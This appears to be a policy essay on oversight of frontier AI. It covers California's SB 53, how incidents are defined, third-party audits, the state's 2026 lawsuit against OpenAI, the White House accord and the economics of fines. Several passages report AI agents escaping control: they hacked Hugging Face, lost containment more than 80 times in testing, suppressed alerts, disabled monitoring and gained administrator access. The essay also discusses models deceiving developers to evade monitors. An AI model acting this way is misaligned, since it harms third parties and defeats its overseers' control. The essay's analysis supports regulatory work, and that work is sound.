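Regulators could still use automated formal checks to settle the narrow claims in a safety case, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. The danger is that developers would offer many proofs of minor claims, and a reviewer would mistake the number of proofs for a strong case.

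### What a regulator faces instead

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer and could check the judge's decisions. A regulator may not learn for years, if ever, whether it judged a developer correctly, so it has little chance to improve with practice.

Unlike a model in a debate, a developer can withhold records, hire lawyers or schedule a launch for the following week. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study received every model on the list and never had to defend a finding in court. A regulator could run its own AI investigators, but the best ones might well come from the company it is examining.

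Other differences favour the regulator. Houdini had instructions to cheat, whereas many of a developer's staff want its safety work to succeed and may say so when it fails. A regulator can interview staff separately, protect those who come forward and punish false statements.

A regulator that can't tell whether a model is safe could also withhold approval until the developer offers better evidence, whereas a Guard that overlooks a backdoor loses the game. Withholding approval would delay some harmless models, and the developer would object. The regulator can do this only if the law lets it block a release and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

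## The early record of AI laws built on developers' own frameworks

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, gives the state no power to approve or block a release, so a regulator cannot refuse to approve a model it is unable to judge. Each developer also writes the standard it has to meet. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had first proposed a stricter bill with outside audits, an emergency shutdown switch and clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 followed as a compromise centred on transparency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

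### A legal duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evaded control.

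The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. Covering internal use is a strength, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

| What the developer must do | What the state or the public receives | What would reveal a breach |
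|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and review it every year | The framework, with reasons for any redactions | A missing subject |
| Follow the framework | No routine evidence | Internal records, or a person who has seen them |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Comparing the summaries with the full assessments |
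| Report on catastrophic risk from internal use | A confidential summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same comparison |
| Report critical safety incidents | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Learning of the incident some other way |

The duty to follow the framework is the most important of these and the hardest to enforce. Confidential summaries and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but the act does not let it enter a developer's premises or test its models. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

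The act also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That exception is fair to honest mistakes, but it would also cover an executive who sincerely and reasonably vouched for a safeguard without knowing that engineers had switched it off. Knowledge was similarly scattered within Boeing.

A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. A weaker rule could therefore be in use for a month before outsiders learn of it. Requiring a justification is useful because several developers had previously changed their frameworks with little explanation.

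### Which incidents count

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

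This fourth category is the only one that could give the state early warning, and it depends heavily on judgement. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That looks closer to the definition than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents were doing ordinary work rather than being tested. But the developer is the first to decide whether the agents were deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe rose, and the state may never hear of an incident that the developer thinks does not meet the definition.

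The public also cannot count the reports that developers did file, because California's public records law does not apply to them and Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymous, aggregated summary until January 2027. A low number in that summary could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to notice problems, or that they read the definition narrowly.

OpenAI itself has asked California for a broader law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The law would require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack. The proposal is a good one, even though a company that already does such monitoring loses little by supporting a rule that also binds its competitors.

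### Audits in other states and in Europe

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the New York act as building on California's, and the Illinois law as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

The other states have taken different approaches to outside checks. The table draws on Weil and on the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

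| Law | What it provides | What exists by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results | The duty is in statute |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five IVOs, approved by the consumer-protection department, whose certificates help a company in court without fully shielding it | The pilot is in statute |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for IVOs, and a register that anyone offering an AI audit must join | Newsom signed both in September; the criteria are still to come |
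| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how the state could license IVOs | A bill could follow in early 2027 |

The Illinois audit is the most direct test of whether developers keep their promises. It may also help California enforce SB 53, because a developer will probably use one framework for both states. A published Illinois audit that found a broken promise would therefore give California's attorney general evidence of a breach. That prospect would give the developer even more reason to want a lenient auditor.

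California's own audit system will take longer. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish application procedures and criteria for IVOs, and until 1 December 2027 to take the next steps on the register. Developers may release several generations of models before then.

The European Union pairs its AI Act with a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees both. The Code includes a measure on risk culture, which an auditor would find as awkward to grade as the Norwegian regulator did. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that the Code also commits companies that sign it to describe how they intend a model to behave. An auditor can test a model against its published description,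 and a model that acts against it has plainly failed to do what its developer intended, but this test doesn't show whether the intended behaviour is safe enough.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first big enforcement action over a frontier developer's testing relies on law much older than SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

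IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

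Bonta's office thinks there may be more, and complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

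The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If a misleading statement reached a million customers and the court counted each customer as a violation, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants court orders that change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these demands are probably more important.

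Bonta called the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. Norwegian investigators made the same kind of inference after a worker's death offshore, and the inference is no sounder here. Evidence that managers saw warnings and carried on would be much stronger. The state does allege that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A court could check that allegation against emails and logs.

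The case has already shown one advantage of an investigation over routine filings. The state learned of the 80 losses of control by questioning OpenAI, while SB 53 had not required the company to report even the most famous one.

### Who would do the checking

Cal OES, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than AI, receives SB 53 reports through a confidential portal. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* places the portal with the state's cybersecurity unit. That unit is well suited to receive reports of hacking, but less obviously suited to receive a developer's argument that its model could not help make a biological weapon.

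The attorney general's office has investigators and can compel answers, but it started with little technical expertise. In late 2025 it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Bonta later told Reuters that a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation would build up the office's knowledge, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax. Even with many more staff, the office would probably fall well short of the hundreds of audit staff that Stein and colleagues thought a national body might need.

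The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ought to be the best-qualified public body in the country, since its job is to evaluate frontier models. In 2026 it hired a new head who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired that person within days. During that spring's alarm over AI hacking, the remaining staff reportedly spent much of their time under a stop-work order that barred them even from talking to other agencies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, gives this account in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He has an interest in how the government regulates OpenAI, but he was also criticising an administration he had served in.

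CAISI's trouble was therefore partly political. A government that has worked for years to catch up with developers' expertise can lose the benefit within a week if it dismisses its experts or forbids them to work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. A commentary in the National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

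1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

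Banks and listed companies have long used this arrangement, and it is reasonable. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It also does not specify who counts as independent, what methods an auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

The third layer is also narrower than it appears, because an auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" is judging them against the developer's own intentions. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all attempts to escape a test environment and the monitor catches 55%, the controls work as intended even though 45% of attempts go unnoticed.

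The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, likes the accord's flexibility and suggests that it may have more force than it seems, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke a public promise. Cato also asks which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution. The threat of enforcement would work best against companies that had made specific promises.

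### Federal power without a published standard

The federal government has also restricted models without waiting for a statute. In June 2026, the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, according to Hyperdimensional. It acted under an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme. Ball wrote that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

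A regulator may sometimes be justified in refusing approval, but if its criteria are unwritten, an auditor cannot check a model against them and a developer cannot work out which evidence would help. Delay is also expensive, since a company recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. The regulator could keep the power to refuse and still publish a list of the evidence it would accept, even if it had to revise that list every few weeks.

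By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would supply such a standard. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these auditors, as they would under the Connecticut pilot. A revised version of the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and much would therefore still depend on what developers had promised.

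### Trust but verify, and the critics

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, is also the fullest defence of them. It starts from the dilemma that a legislature that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by relying on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify their claims. The state can then use what it learns to write later laws.

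This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a much weaker description of what California can now verify, because the state receives summaries and has no routine way to compare them with the work they summarise. The Carnegie writers accept that California needs better evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents, and call the law a first step.

The contributors' biographies also illustrate how few specialists there are. The Carnegie Endowment notes that one contributor now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, while Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's new assessors. None of this makes the argument wrong, and the move to Cal OES is presumably good for the state. But a regulator that wanted a reviewer with no connection to the industry would have few people to choose from.

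Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It argues that the state laws were necessary but do not guarantee that any framework is adequate. Under its plan, the federal government would set minimum standards for every framework and never lower the level of safety they require. That would stop developers from weakening their promises below the minimum, but a rule against lowering the standards could also preserve an early mistake.

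ARI would have different people check compliance and judge adequacy. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. Because ARI sees no healthy market in verifiers yet, government examiners would do all the work at first. In a second phase, the developer would also choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while government examiners would still do some of the work.

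Using two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, would provide a second check and allow their findings to be compared. If the verifiers that developers chose regularly found fewer problems, everyone could see how much developers gained by choosing their own, much as the re-checks in Gujarat exposed the auditors whom factories had hired.

The weak point in ARI's plan is that it expects the government to need private help because of the volume of work, not because officials lack competence. American meat inspectors had permanent access to plants and still couldn't judge most plants' plans, and CAISI's staff were forbidden to work for part of 2026. ARI calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, which would help. Until those exist, the choice is between a government that may not be able to judge adequacy and private verifiers paid by the developer.

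California's advisers have moved closer to the critics' position. A state report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that California set baseline standards itself and that licensed IVOs turn them into tests. The IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The advisers also suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One of the advisers, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed regulatory markets in which developers would choose their own regulator.

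The change would address a complaint from auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, which suggests that paying auditors from a central fund would not remove this pressure as long as developers control access.

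### Would a fine deter?

Suppose a developer that cares only about money can save $50 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework requires. If the chance of detection and punishment is *p* and the fine is *F*, the expected fine is *pF*, so the developer is better off complying only if *pF* is greater than $50 million.

SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, the fine for a single violation would be at most a fiftieth of what the developer saved. If another law allowed a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, and the developer's turnover was $40 billion, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. The developer would then comply if *p* was above 50/1,200, or about 4%.

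| Invented penalty | Fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $50 million saving | The same for a $500 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day for 100 days | $100 million | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| A tenth of the largest turnover fine | $120 million | 42% | No chance is high enough |
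| The largest turnover fine, 3% of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 4% | 42% |

The second row is there because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each day without the safeguard as a new violation, the cap would limit the developer's total penalty far less than it appears to. A legislature could resolve this by adding a sentence that defines how violations are counted.

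The last column may better reflect the decisions that matter most. Skipping one test might save a few million dollars, but a safeguard that delays a major release could cost hundreds of millions. As a developer's lawyers will know, courts and regulators also seldom impose the largest fine available.

A larger fine doesn't help if nobody can detect the breach. Suppose outsiders learn of one breach in five and the regulator can prove half of those. Then *p* is 10%, which is enough for the full turnover fine to deter the breach that saves $50 million but not the one that saves $500 million. An annual audit or a protected whistleblower could raise *p* considerably, while more money for lawyers would mainly help with proof.

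For a safeguard that the framework never mentioned, *p* is zero, because leaving it out breaks no promise. A heavy fine for breaking one's own framework may do some harm, since it makes specific promises riskier and would give the developer a reason to replace "we will test every model before internal use" with "we may test models where appropriate". Larger fines would therefore have to come with minimum standards for frameworks, or they could leave auditors with less to check.

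### Pressures other than fines

A court order can change a developer's conduct even when a fine would be trivial. In the OpenAI case, a judge could in principle require isolated test environments or outside monitoring, and then enforce the order. California also has leverage over OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring. When Bonta cleared it, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico story relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Few other developers have given the state such an agreement, so it lacks this leverage over most of them.

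Employees can reveal what the filings omit. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the law's protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that late amendments narrowed this group. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The November report would add contractors and former employees.

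The protection also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An engineer who told METR about a skipped test would not be protected, even if the company had invited METR in. This is a serious gap for any system that depends on auditors interviewing staff, and OpenAI has already dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outside evaluators. Legislators could close the gap by adding licensed verifiers to the list.

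Regulators can also put pressure on developers by restricting access to their market, but developers can put pressure on regulators by withholding models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. A regulator that is too demanding could leave its public without the newest models while the developer continues to operate elsewhere. California is in a stronger position because so many of the companies' researchers live there. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the companies could not move them all within months.

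California's November report proposes adding the most drastic power, an order to shut a model down. To issue one, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and Cal OES would have to investigate afterwards. The report also recommends that developers show in advance that they can shut their models down. An auditor could check this with a drill.

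Such an order would deter a developer far more than a $1 million fine, because a week without its main product could cost it much more. But officials would have to recognise the emergency in time, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. The report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which may still be slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about 60 hours. None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them.
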